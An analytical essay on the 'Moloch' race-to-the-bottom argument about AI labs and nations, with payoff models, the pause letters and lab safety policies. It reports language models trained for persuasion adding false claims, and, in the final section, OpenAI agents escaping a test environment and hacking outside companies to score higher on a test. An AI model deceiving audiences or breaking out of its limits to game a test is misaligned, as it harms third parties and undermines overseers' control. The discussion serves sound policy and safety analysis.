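# Moloch in the AI race debate: Liv Boeree, Max Tegmark and the race-to-the-bottom argument

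## What Moloch means and how Liv Boeree popularised it

In arguments about artificial intelligence, Moloch is a name for incentives that make competitors sacrifice what they value to keep up with one another, until all are worse off. The usual example is an arms race. Each country spends more on weapons because it expects its rivals to do the same, and every country ends up no safer and with less to spend on its citizens.

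The name entered the AI debate because the companies building the most capable systems seem to be in a similar situation. Two people who did much to introduce it were Liv Boeree, a British science communicator who trained in astrophysics and became a poker champion, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all*, a November 2023 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Boeree said that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities), but then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. On her account, each new entrant pushed all the companies to put more of their resources into progress and less into safety.

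The word "Moloch" occurs several times in the Hebrew Bible, mostly in Leviticus, in passages that condemn child sacrifice. Scholars disagree about whether it meant a god or a type of offering. By the nineteenth century writers were using it for any cause that demanded too great a sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg made Moloch the monster of his poem "Howl" (1956), where many readers take it to stand for capitalism. The current sense comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who started from Ginsberg's poem in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (July 2014) and reinterpreted the monster as a failure of coordination, in which competition goes wrong and no competitor can stop it alone. Boeree said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 314, *Liv Boeree*, August 2022) that the essay might be her favourite piece of writing. She tells the ancient story as one about a cult that sacrificed its children to win wars,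 though she allows that the cult may never have existed. Leviticus doesn't mention this motive, but the analogy depends on it, because it means the worshippers are trading what they love most for an advantage over their rivals.

### How the trap works

Boeree likes to explain the idea with a concert in a football stadium, an example she gives most fully in another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. Everyone starts out seated on a slope with a decent view. A few people at the front stand up to see better, so those behind them have to stand to get their view back, and this continues up the rows until the whole stadium is standing. The people at the front have lost their advantage, and everyone's legs are tired. Sitting back down is harder than standing up was, because anyone who sits alone sees only backs, and the stadium is too loud for the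 crowd to agree to sit together. As she put it to Fridman, you can't restore the better state from inside the system, so somebody has to coordinate it from above.

Game theorists and bloggers use the term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which each of many competitors gains by making a choice that harms them all if everyone makes it. Boeree has renamed it a "Moloch trap."

Its smallest version, the prisoner's dilemma, has only two players. The police hold two prisoners apart and press each to inform on the other. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by informing. So both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Boeree adds the standard condition that they play only once. People who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, since a betrayal can be punished the next time.

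The logic is the same with more players, and cheating is easier to hide. Boeree's example on Hear This Idea is a lake shared by fish farmers. If they all fit expensive filters, the water stays clean and they all earn more. But each would earn even more by quietly switching off one filter while the others keep theirs running. When enough farmers do this, the lake fills with waste and everyone's catch falls.

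### What feeds a trap

In her interviews, Boeree names several conditions that make a contest more likely to end up like the lake. One is a reward tied to a single narrow measure. She told Fridman that a crowded, highly competitive system that reduces everything to likes or retweets is bound to become a race to the bottom, meaning a competition in which each side cuts a standard because its rivals do or may. She makes the same complaint about profit, though she says she is very fond of capitalism.

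Another is poor information about rivals, which she illustrates with doping in sport. She says that if a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has only a 5% chance of cheating, it is very likely that at least one of them cheats. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 30 are clean is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so there is about a 79% chance that at least one cheats. A runner who works this out finds it much easier to justify doping too.

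The problem gets worse when prizes are large and penalties weak, when no body can make the players coordinate, and when there are many players, because a large group finds it harder to agree. Greenberg suggested a way for players to bind themselves in advance, so that each team could prove to the others that it would stay clean. Boeree counted that as another form of coordination, which in her view need not be centralised. She also conceded that the Olympics still have doping scandals despite having a governing body, national committees and a list of banned drugs. A central authority therefore helps, but it does not guarantee cooperation when the prize is large enough and there are many competitors.

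These conditions don't all belong to the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by informing whatever the other does, so knowing the other's plans would change nothing. Doubt about rivals matters when people would gladly compete fairly if they were sure everyone else would, and cheat only because they aren't sure. Much of what Boeree describes sounds more like this second situation. The difference affects which solutions could work, because reluctant cheats may stop once they can check on one another, whereas the prisoners would need someone to punish informing.

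### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Boeree thinks competition drives much of the world's progress. She considers it healthy when the rewards to each player line up with the good of the whole. One of her examples is the Olympics, which give the whole world something to watch together even though the number of medals is fixed. Another is the rival teams at the CERN physics laboratory that raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results. Competition among social media companies to build the most addictive product is unhealthy by this standard, but it would be healthy if they competed to be best at explaining complicated subjects or at leaving their users happy.

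Boeree prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" to the game theorists' "positive-sum" and "negative-sum", partly, she joked on Hear This Idea, to avoid annoying game theorists. Chess is strictly zero-sum, since one player's win is the other's loss, but Boeree also counts the side effects. If two players learn something and become friends, she considers the world a little better off.

That makes the test intuitive but loose, since its result depends on who belongs to "the whole". Greenberg noticed this about the prisoner's dilemma itself, remarking that it is an odd example because the rest of us may want the prisoners in jail. Similarly, two shops in a price war would both earn more if they kept their prices up, but their customers are glad to pay less. The price war may therefore be healthy by Boeree's test even though it traps the shops. Likewise, to argue that a race among AI companies is bad,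 one has to show that it harms everyone else, not merely that it is expensive or exhausting for the companies.

The label may also depend on the outcome instead of the mechanism. When Greenberg asked about one-party states, Boeree said that a dystopian dictatorship probably resulted from a Molochian process, since ruthless people accumulate power fastest. A benevolent one-party state would not count, because its end state is desirable. Yet identical struggles could have produced both regimes. She recognises part of the difficulty, granting that judging outcomes good or bad needs moral philosophy and is "a bit speculative", but she thinks most people can tell a good contest from a bad one when they see it.

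### A villain "with a name and a face"

Economists already had many terms for these situations, including tragedy of the commons, coordination problem and social dilemma. Boeree told Greenberg that she likes Moloch because it covers them all and supplies a bad guy "with a name and a face". On Hear This Idea, she said she is personifying a "blind, dumb collection of economic forces" because people remember things through stories and like those stories to have good guys and bad guys. She agreed with her host that Moloch is a strange villain, since there is no one in charge who could be removed.

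Greenberg thought personifying the problem helped with recruitment, since people rally against an enemy more readily than against an abstraction. There is some sign of this in the emails Boeree was regularly getting by late 2023 from strangers with plans for solving Moloch, though she said many of the plans weren't viable. People disagree about whether the personification also draws attention away from the decision-makers.

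Boeree made her boldest claim about Moloch when Greenberg asked whether it was a source of many of the world's biggest problems, and she replied that "arguably, it's the source". In her examples, companies and countries burn the cheapest fuel, which is usually the dirtiest, for fear of falling behind, and cattle farmers on the edge of the Amazon clear forest because the farmer down the road will clear it otherwise. She said competition also pushes news outlets to use inflammatory headlines and AI companies to hurry.

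The list is persuasive evidence that one pattern turns up in many places, but much weaker evidence that competition is the main cause in each. A monopoly that had cheap coal and didn't have to pay for the damage would burn the coal even without competitors. Boeree had been more careful in 2022. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she called Moloch the "generator function" of existential risk, a phrase she credits to Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on global catastrophic risks. It means roughly the process that keeps producing new ways for humanity to destroy itself. She immediately added that Moloch did not cover all existential risks, since an asteroid strike, for example, does not result from competition. Even in the 2023 interview she excluded plain sadism, and when Greenberg raised violent ideologies she said she could not answer with any certainty. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and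 the case for worrying about an AI race doesn't depend on the broader one.

### From beauty filters to the AI race

Boeree's first film about Moloch, *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*, covered Instagram filters, which subtly reshape faces in photographs, rather than AI. It came out roughly a year before the Fridman interview. While trying to build a following, she had noticed that filtered pictures of her got more likes, and that once she had seen the filtered version of a photo she had been fond of, she no longer liked the original. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too, but they kept using them because everyone else did, or because they assumed everyone else did. Boeree explained on Hear This Idea that believing rivals use filters is enough to create the pressure, even if the belief is false.

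The example is vivid because it comes from Boeree's own life, but it also shows how weak a trap can be. When she took a public stand against the filters, she gained followers. She said in the Clearer Thinking interview that some traps are stronger than others. She thought a Cold War government facing a rival with far more warheads had no real choice, while an influencer can refuse and may even benefit from refusing. Calling a race an example of Moloch doesn't establish how strong the trap is.

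Her second film, *Moloch: The Media Wars*, is about the news and social media. She outlined its argument to Fridman in August 2022, while she was still making the film under the title *The Attention Wars*. She argued that newspapers, platforms and individual posters all compete for attention, and that the surest way to win it is to get people to comment and share, which anger does best. Disgusted or frightened people tend to turn away, she said, citing studies she did not name, while enraged people pass the story on. In her account, outlets therefore use worse and worse tactics to stay in business, and the public ends up divided over basic facts. She doubted that the platforms' founders had ever intended this.

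AI was a small part of Boeree's account at this stage. While explaining Moloch to Fridman, she mentioned it once, saying that the race to AGI was "kind of potentially" such a situation. She spent more time on Win-Win, a character she had invented as Moloch's opposite. She described Moloch as posing as a god of win-lose contests while making everybody lose. Win-Win enjoys some rivalry, limited so that it doesn't harm bystanders, but otherwise prefers cooperation. Boeree planned to name a podcast after Win-Win, though she admitted that she did not know how it would prevail.

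OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and by the following spring AI had moved towards the centre of her work. On 16 March 2023 she appeared on the institute's podcast, in *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The episode still put her earlier topics first, covering filters, scientific citations and new institutions, and turned to AI only after half an hour. In the same month the institute published its open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 March Boeree released *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (Boeree and Schmachtenberger, 2023) as part of her Moloch series, alongside the two films. The premise of this hour-and-a-half conversation was that AI would increase the pressure on an economic system already built on competition and exponential growth. One chapter is titled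 "Moloch Driving AI Development".

The Win-Win podcast followed within months. Its eighth episode, with the business author Simon Sinek, came out on 13 September 2023, according to upcarta's *Liv Boeree*, a user-maintained list of her videos and episodes. The podcast is about competition in general, and a February 2024 episode dealt with embryo screening. Her TED talk on competition in AI went online in November 2023.

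By then other writers had picked up the image. A forum post, *Moloch an illustrated primer*, credited Boeree's two films with popularising it and applied it to the crush around an airport baggage carousel. In July 2023, the month the film *Oppenheimer* opened, the fashion and culture magazine *Dazed* published a long article, *How to kill Moloch* (Waite, 2023), which linked the atom bomb to the AI arms race and blamed Moloch for both. Boeree and Tegmark both feature in *The Scouts* (Mills, Warner and colleagues), an episode of the podcast series *The Last Invention*. Its producers bill her as a game theorist and one of two guests who describe a "narrow path" between limitless potential and irreversible loss.

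The Future of Life Institute has also kept using the name. On 29 September 2026 it released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens about a short film on the AI race. The institute put both Moloch and the AI race in the episode's title, whereas its podcast conversation three and a half years earlier had covered beauty filters and scientific citations before reaching AI.

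## How the argument is applied to AI labs and nations

Boeree's main statement about AI is her TED talk *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, which she gave in October 2023. It starts with beauty filters and clickbait, then turns to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

According to Boeree, the labs compete for computing power, money and talented staff, which pushes all of them to move fast. Even a chief executive who believes their own team could build powerful AI safely becomes more reckless, because a less careful rival may release its system first if the team takes its time. Most labs also have to satisfy investors with short-term goals, however benevolent their official mission, which makes the problem worse. The rush comes at the expense of safety testing, which Boeree counted among the "slow boring stuff" when she spoke to the cardiologist Eric Topol on his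 podcast Ground Truths in January 2024.

Boeree told Topol that some AI leaders also have the wrong mindset, but that even perfectly enlightened ones would face the same dilemma. A commenter who works on game theory replied to her forum post about the talk that being willing to refuse to race might not help at all, since a chief executive who did so could lose the job.

The argument assumes that powerful AI is not trivially easy to align with human interests. If it were, Boeree told Topol, more competition would be welcome because everyone would get the benefits sooner. She objects to speed because she has seen no compelling argument that AI development is heading in a good direction. Someone who thinks the danger is small can therefore accept her account of competition and still want the labs to move quickly.

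### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark thinks the danger is very large. On episode 371 of the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, soon after his institute published its letter asking for a pause, he described the leaders of the top labs as idealists who see huge potential in AI but can't slow down alone, because they would fall behind and their shareholders could replace them. He blamed Moloch for this and wanted outside pressure on all the labs at once.

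Tegmark's account differs from Boeree's mainly in what the winner gets. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the conversation, he says that if AGI arrives very soon, as a black box nobody understands, he is "very confident they're going to lose control" of it, whoever "they" are. He therefore calls the contest a suicide race, meaning that everyone loses no matter who finishes first.

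Tegmark developed the idea in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He criticized the "entente" strategy, a term he took from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation. Under it, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI by scaling up quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. Tegmark argued that this virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He wrote that, unlike in an arms race, where the winner at least ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose massively if either finishes the AI race.

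That conclusion assumes that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. Tegmark's evidence is that progress on control has been slow, that labs spend much less on it than on capability, and that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He also challenged readers to produce a plan for controlling AGI. He reasoned that a lab with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, because if it lost the race, it would be better off with the winner's system under control.

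This is a good argument that no lab has a convincing plan, but it doesn't show that control will fail. Tegmark himself calls success in time "highly unlikely", not impossible. He defines a suicide race as one that both sides are sure to lose. That would be true only if loss of control were certain, and his evidence doesn't show that it is.

### The reply about China

Tegmark disputes the usual objection to slowing down, which is that China would carry on. He told Fridman that the Chinese government also fears losing control, and gave a precedent from biotechnology, where the government had jailed a scientist over a human genetics experiment it considered too risky. In *The Hopium Wars* he added that countries set safety standards for medicines and aircraft out of self-interest and could do the same for AI.

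If he is right about the danger, this is a strong reply, since Beijing has no more reason than Washington to build something that would overthrow it. But Beijing would also have to believe in the danger, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss-of-control risks, though the teacher isn't sure what to make of it. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign in June 2026 of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries (Ferguson, 2026).

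Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it is hard to call AI development in the United States and China a single race, because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If he is right, an American rush to AGI might be a response to a rival that is trying to do something else.

### One race, two games

Boeree and Tegmark both use the word "Moloch", but the situations they describe can be different games. In a simple example with invented payoffs, two labs each choose to be careful or fast. Without a catastrophe, each lab gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 1. Whenever at least one lab is fast, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and both labs then get 0.

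Against a careful rival, being fast yields 4(1 − p) on average and being careful yields 3, so being fast is better only if p is below 1/4. Against a fast rival, being fast yields 2(1 − p) on average and being careful yields 1 − p, so being fast is better for any p below 1.

| Chance of catastrophe | Rival careful: careful / fast pays | Rival fast: careful / fast pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 / 3.6 | 0.9 / 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
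| 50% | 3 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 | Assurance game |
| 100% | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Racing never helps |

When p is below 1/4, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race though both would prefer to be careful together. From 1/4 up to 1, they are in an assurance game. Each prefers to be careful if it is confident that the other will be, and to race otherwise. At exactly 1/4, a lab with a careful rival does equally well by racing or being careful. The race is a suicide race in Tegmark's strict sense only when p = 1.

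The assurance game describes Boeree's chief executive, who would gladly go slowly if the others did. The greater the danger, the less a lab needs to trust its rival for being careful to be the better choice. With these numbers, the probability that the rival will be careful has to be above (1 − p)/3p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. A lab therefore has to be about 78% sure of its rival at a 30% risk, but only 33% sure at a 50% risk.

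The example leaves out a lot. It has only two labs, which choose once and at the same time. In it, careful development carries no risk, and two fast labs are no more dangerous than one. The score for catastrophe is strangely mild, only one point below the score for losing the race. If catastrophe scored −6 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 25% to 10%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same structure with more general payoffs. Its threshold depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, especially for a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing.

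The post partly answered Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build warheads without using them, but on the safety movement's own view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. If a rival builds it in secret and manages to control it, a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

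Both objections make defeat look worse. This doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on the payoff from racing against a careful rival, but it does increase the trust required. If losing to a fast rival is worth −5 instead of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%, a lab must be 78% sure that its rival will be careful, instead of 33%. People who fear a Chinese victory therefore have good reason to insist on strict verification, but not to assume that China would cheat whatever happened.

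### When labs judge the danger differently

So far both labs have agreed on p. Suppose instead that one puts it at 10% and the other at 50%. The optimistic lab races whatever its rival does. The worried lab can see this, so it races too, because it expects 1 from racing and only 0.5 from not racing. One optimistic lab is therefore enough to make both race, and by their own estimates the optimistic lab can now expect 1.8 and the worried lab 1, when each could have had 3 if neither had raced.

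Self-confidence can have the same effect. Suppose each lab thinks its own fast development carries a 10% risk and its rival's carries 50%. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and that only the first system matters. Against a careful rival, each lab then expects a payoff of 3.6 from racing and 3 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it expects 1.4 from racing, because the average risk is 30%, and 0.5 from being careful. So both race. But if each is right about the other, the true risk is 50% for both, and their self-confidence has led them to treat an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma. This is an uncomfortable result for any lab that justifies its speed by saying it is more responsible than its competitors.

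Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had distinguished these games before the pause letter. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an arms race in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other side if it has more of them. In a single round, building is always the better choice. The paper then describes a "suicide race", in which any building destroys everything. Grace used that phrase months before Tegmark's interview. In an intermediate version, building carries a 50% chance of doom. A side that builds alone can expect −1, against 0 if both hold back. If its rival builds, it can expect −6 if it builds too and −10 if it doesn't. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does.

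Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one case the rival puts all its effort into capability, and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. Even then, the best response in her model is to work entirely on safety, because she assumes half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. She admits the model is crude. The result depends heavily on that fraction, and a rival in a hurry might ignore other people's safety research.

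Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good for the racers, even from a selfish point of view. She considers it a fair objection that the labs are visibly racing, but both can be true. In an assurance game, two labs will race if each expects the other to, even if both would rather stop.

### Knowing more about rivals

Boeree's doping example suggests that labs should know more about one another, because uncertainty about opponents tempts an honest runner to cheat. However, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

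In their model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. An "enmity" setting determines how bad each team considers a rival's success, from not bad at all to as bad as a disaster. The paper then calculates the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs the same.

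For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows every team's. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model, but knowing only one's own capability is sometimes more dangerous than knowing everyone's. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

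The model also gives some support to Boeree's complaint that each new lab made the race worse. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the model sets enmity at 1 and capabilities up to 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60%. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking.

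The conflict with Boeree is smaller than it seems, because her runner wants to know whether the others are cheating, while the teams in the model learn how strong the others are. Two labs in an assurance game would benefit from proof that both were testing properly, but they might be worse off if they learned that their capabilities were nearly equal. It may be hard to reveal one without the other, since an inspector who checks a lab's safety tests will probably see how capable its models are. Armstrong and colleagues note the opposite problem, that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

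If AI is dangerous enough that racing is never worthwhile, making this widely known could achieve much of what an agreement would. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it is a bad idea.

### Language models that compete for an audience

All of these models assume that competitors can gain by lowering a standard. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect in an experiment where the competitors were language models instead of companies. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news stories. A model wrote two messages from the same source material, such as a product description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked a favourite.

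One training method taught the model to write more like the winning message. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the text-feedback results, with gains in percentage points above a 50% win rate against the original model.

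| Task and harm measured | Model | Gain | Harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% to 4.79% |
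| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models, so harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

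The increases are mostly small in absolute terms. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%, and doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation fell. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a bargain well, since its misrepresentation rose while it gained almost nothing. In the one case El and Zou tested on people, the persuasive effect held, and participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

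When El and Zou tested the two training methods against each other, the average difference was under two points on every task. If every seller trained its model this way, most of the advantage would disappear and the extra deception would remain, much like the standing crowd in Boeree's stadium. But the experiment can't separate the effects of competition from those of persuasion, since a monopolist that trained a model only to persuade customers might get the same false claims.

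El and Zou tested language models in simulated markets. The blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), traced their paper's title to Scott Alexander's essay and argued that the evolutionary forces he described apply to AI agents in exactly the same way as to people. The selection is similar, but the models never had to decide whether to give up something they valued. Nobody in the simulated markets had to choose between testing a system properly and releasing it before a rival, as the chief executive in Boeree's account does.

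## The remedies it supports and how they have fared

A lab that slows down alone may only lose its place in the race, so Boeree and Tegmark favour remedies that apply to all labs at once or that change what a lab gains by being careful.

### A pause for every lab at once

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and cover every important developer, and that governments impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. These terms suit an assurance game, where labs need proof of one another's restraint. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, stressed that the request was narrow and would let most AI research continue and systems already on the market stay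 there.

Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both signed. The institute counts more than 30,000 signatures, though some accounts give over 50,000.

Tegmark chose a six-month pause partly to answer people worried about China, which he thought could not catch up in that time. He also thought public pressure would help executives justify a pause to their shareholders, as long as every lab paused together.

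No lab stopped, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) says Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing. That fits the Moloch argument well enough, but it also shows that signing commits people to very little.

The main objection to a pause was that the labs would have had nothing useful to do during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues nearly the opposite, that alignment research was already going well and that methods such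 as training on human feedback had turned language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants.

Amodei's objection is stronger for laboratory research than for institutions. In 2026 he and others were asking for outside evaluators and ways to verify a slowdown, and people could have started designing those in 2023 without a more capable model to study.

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, released in October 2025, called for a prohibition with no time limit on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds. The institute set two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the first signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey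 Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The conditions partly answer Amodei's question about what the time is for. But Tegmark's point that China would not catch up in six months doesn't support a ban that could last for decades, and no group of companies could maintain such a ban without governments. The pause letter made the Moloch argument without using the name when it described labs locked in an "out-of-control race", while the short text of the 2025 statement doesn't mention competition.

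The paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a less sweeping scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the danger, put precautions in place and met safety thresholds. In the weakest version, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Its advantage over a fixed six-month pause is that developers always have a reason to stop and a test for resuming. The scheme is difficult because rivals must pause even if their own models have not failed a test.

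### A race to the top

Boeree has also put some hope in labs competing to be safe. Her encouraging examples included OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment research and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on controlling superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both leaders left, Leike for Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share.

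The scaling policies lasted longer, but they came to depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has included a provision that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The company dropped that flat promise when it revised the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on.

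Both companies make a reasonable argument, the same one Boeree attributes to her worried chief executive. But a promise that depends on rivals' caution offers the least protection when a reckless competitor appears, just when the public would most want the promise kept.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the race to the top works mainly through imitation. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

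This would change the payoffs, because a careful lab would gain staff that a careless one loses. In the two-lab example with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a guaranteed bonus of slightly more than 0.9 for being careful would end the prisoner's dilemma. It is hard to tell whether real labs gain anything close to that. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, and a practice that attracts recruits may involve little sacrifice.

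He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) makes this the main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws other labs into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is a bad trade if its "top" is still far too low, as he believes it is. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

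In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. It has since begun working with them, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. If competitors adopt the practice, that will be better evidence for his theory than the stories about recruits, although it may be hard to tell how much the government influenced them.

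### Treaties and their precedents

Boeree is optimistic about coordination partly because of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the cuts in nuclear arsenals and the Antarctic Treaty. These show that rival states can agree to hold back, but each was easier in at least one important way than an AI treaty would be.

| Agreement | What others can check | Who has to comply | Cost of complying |
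|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production and trade of known chemicals | Nearly every country, but few large producers | Modest, because industry developed substitutes |
| US–Russian nuclear cuts | Missiles, bombers and silos | Two countries | Limited, because each keeps a deterrent |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Bases, which other members may inspect | Twelve countries at first | Small, because nobody had much there to give up |
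| A limit on frontier AI | Large data centres, but also software advances that are easy to hide | A few American companies, and China's | Possibly enormous |

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most popular of these comparisons. An engineer at Meta cited it in support of the employees' letter of July 2026. The protocol's members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive than refusing, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Limits on chip exports might serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions. But refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, and there is no similar substitute for a more capable model.

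The stakes in arms control are closer to those in AI. The United States and Russia still hold most of the world's nuclear warheads, but far fewer than at the peak in the 1980s. They could accept some doubt about compliance because a few hidden warheads would not have disarmed the other side. If a single secret training run could produce a decisive advantage, an AI treaty would need much better verification. Arms treaties can also lapse, as New START, the last one limiting the two largest arsenals, did in February 2026.

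Antarctica is the best argument for acting early, because the countries involved reached an agreement before they had much to lose. It is too late for that with AI, because much is already at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The small number of frontier labs and the size of their data centres do help. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, could also do some of the work of arms inspectors.

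### Stopping for repairs

The labs' conduct in 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether one of them can slow down alone. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training.

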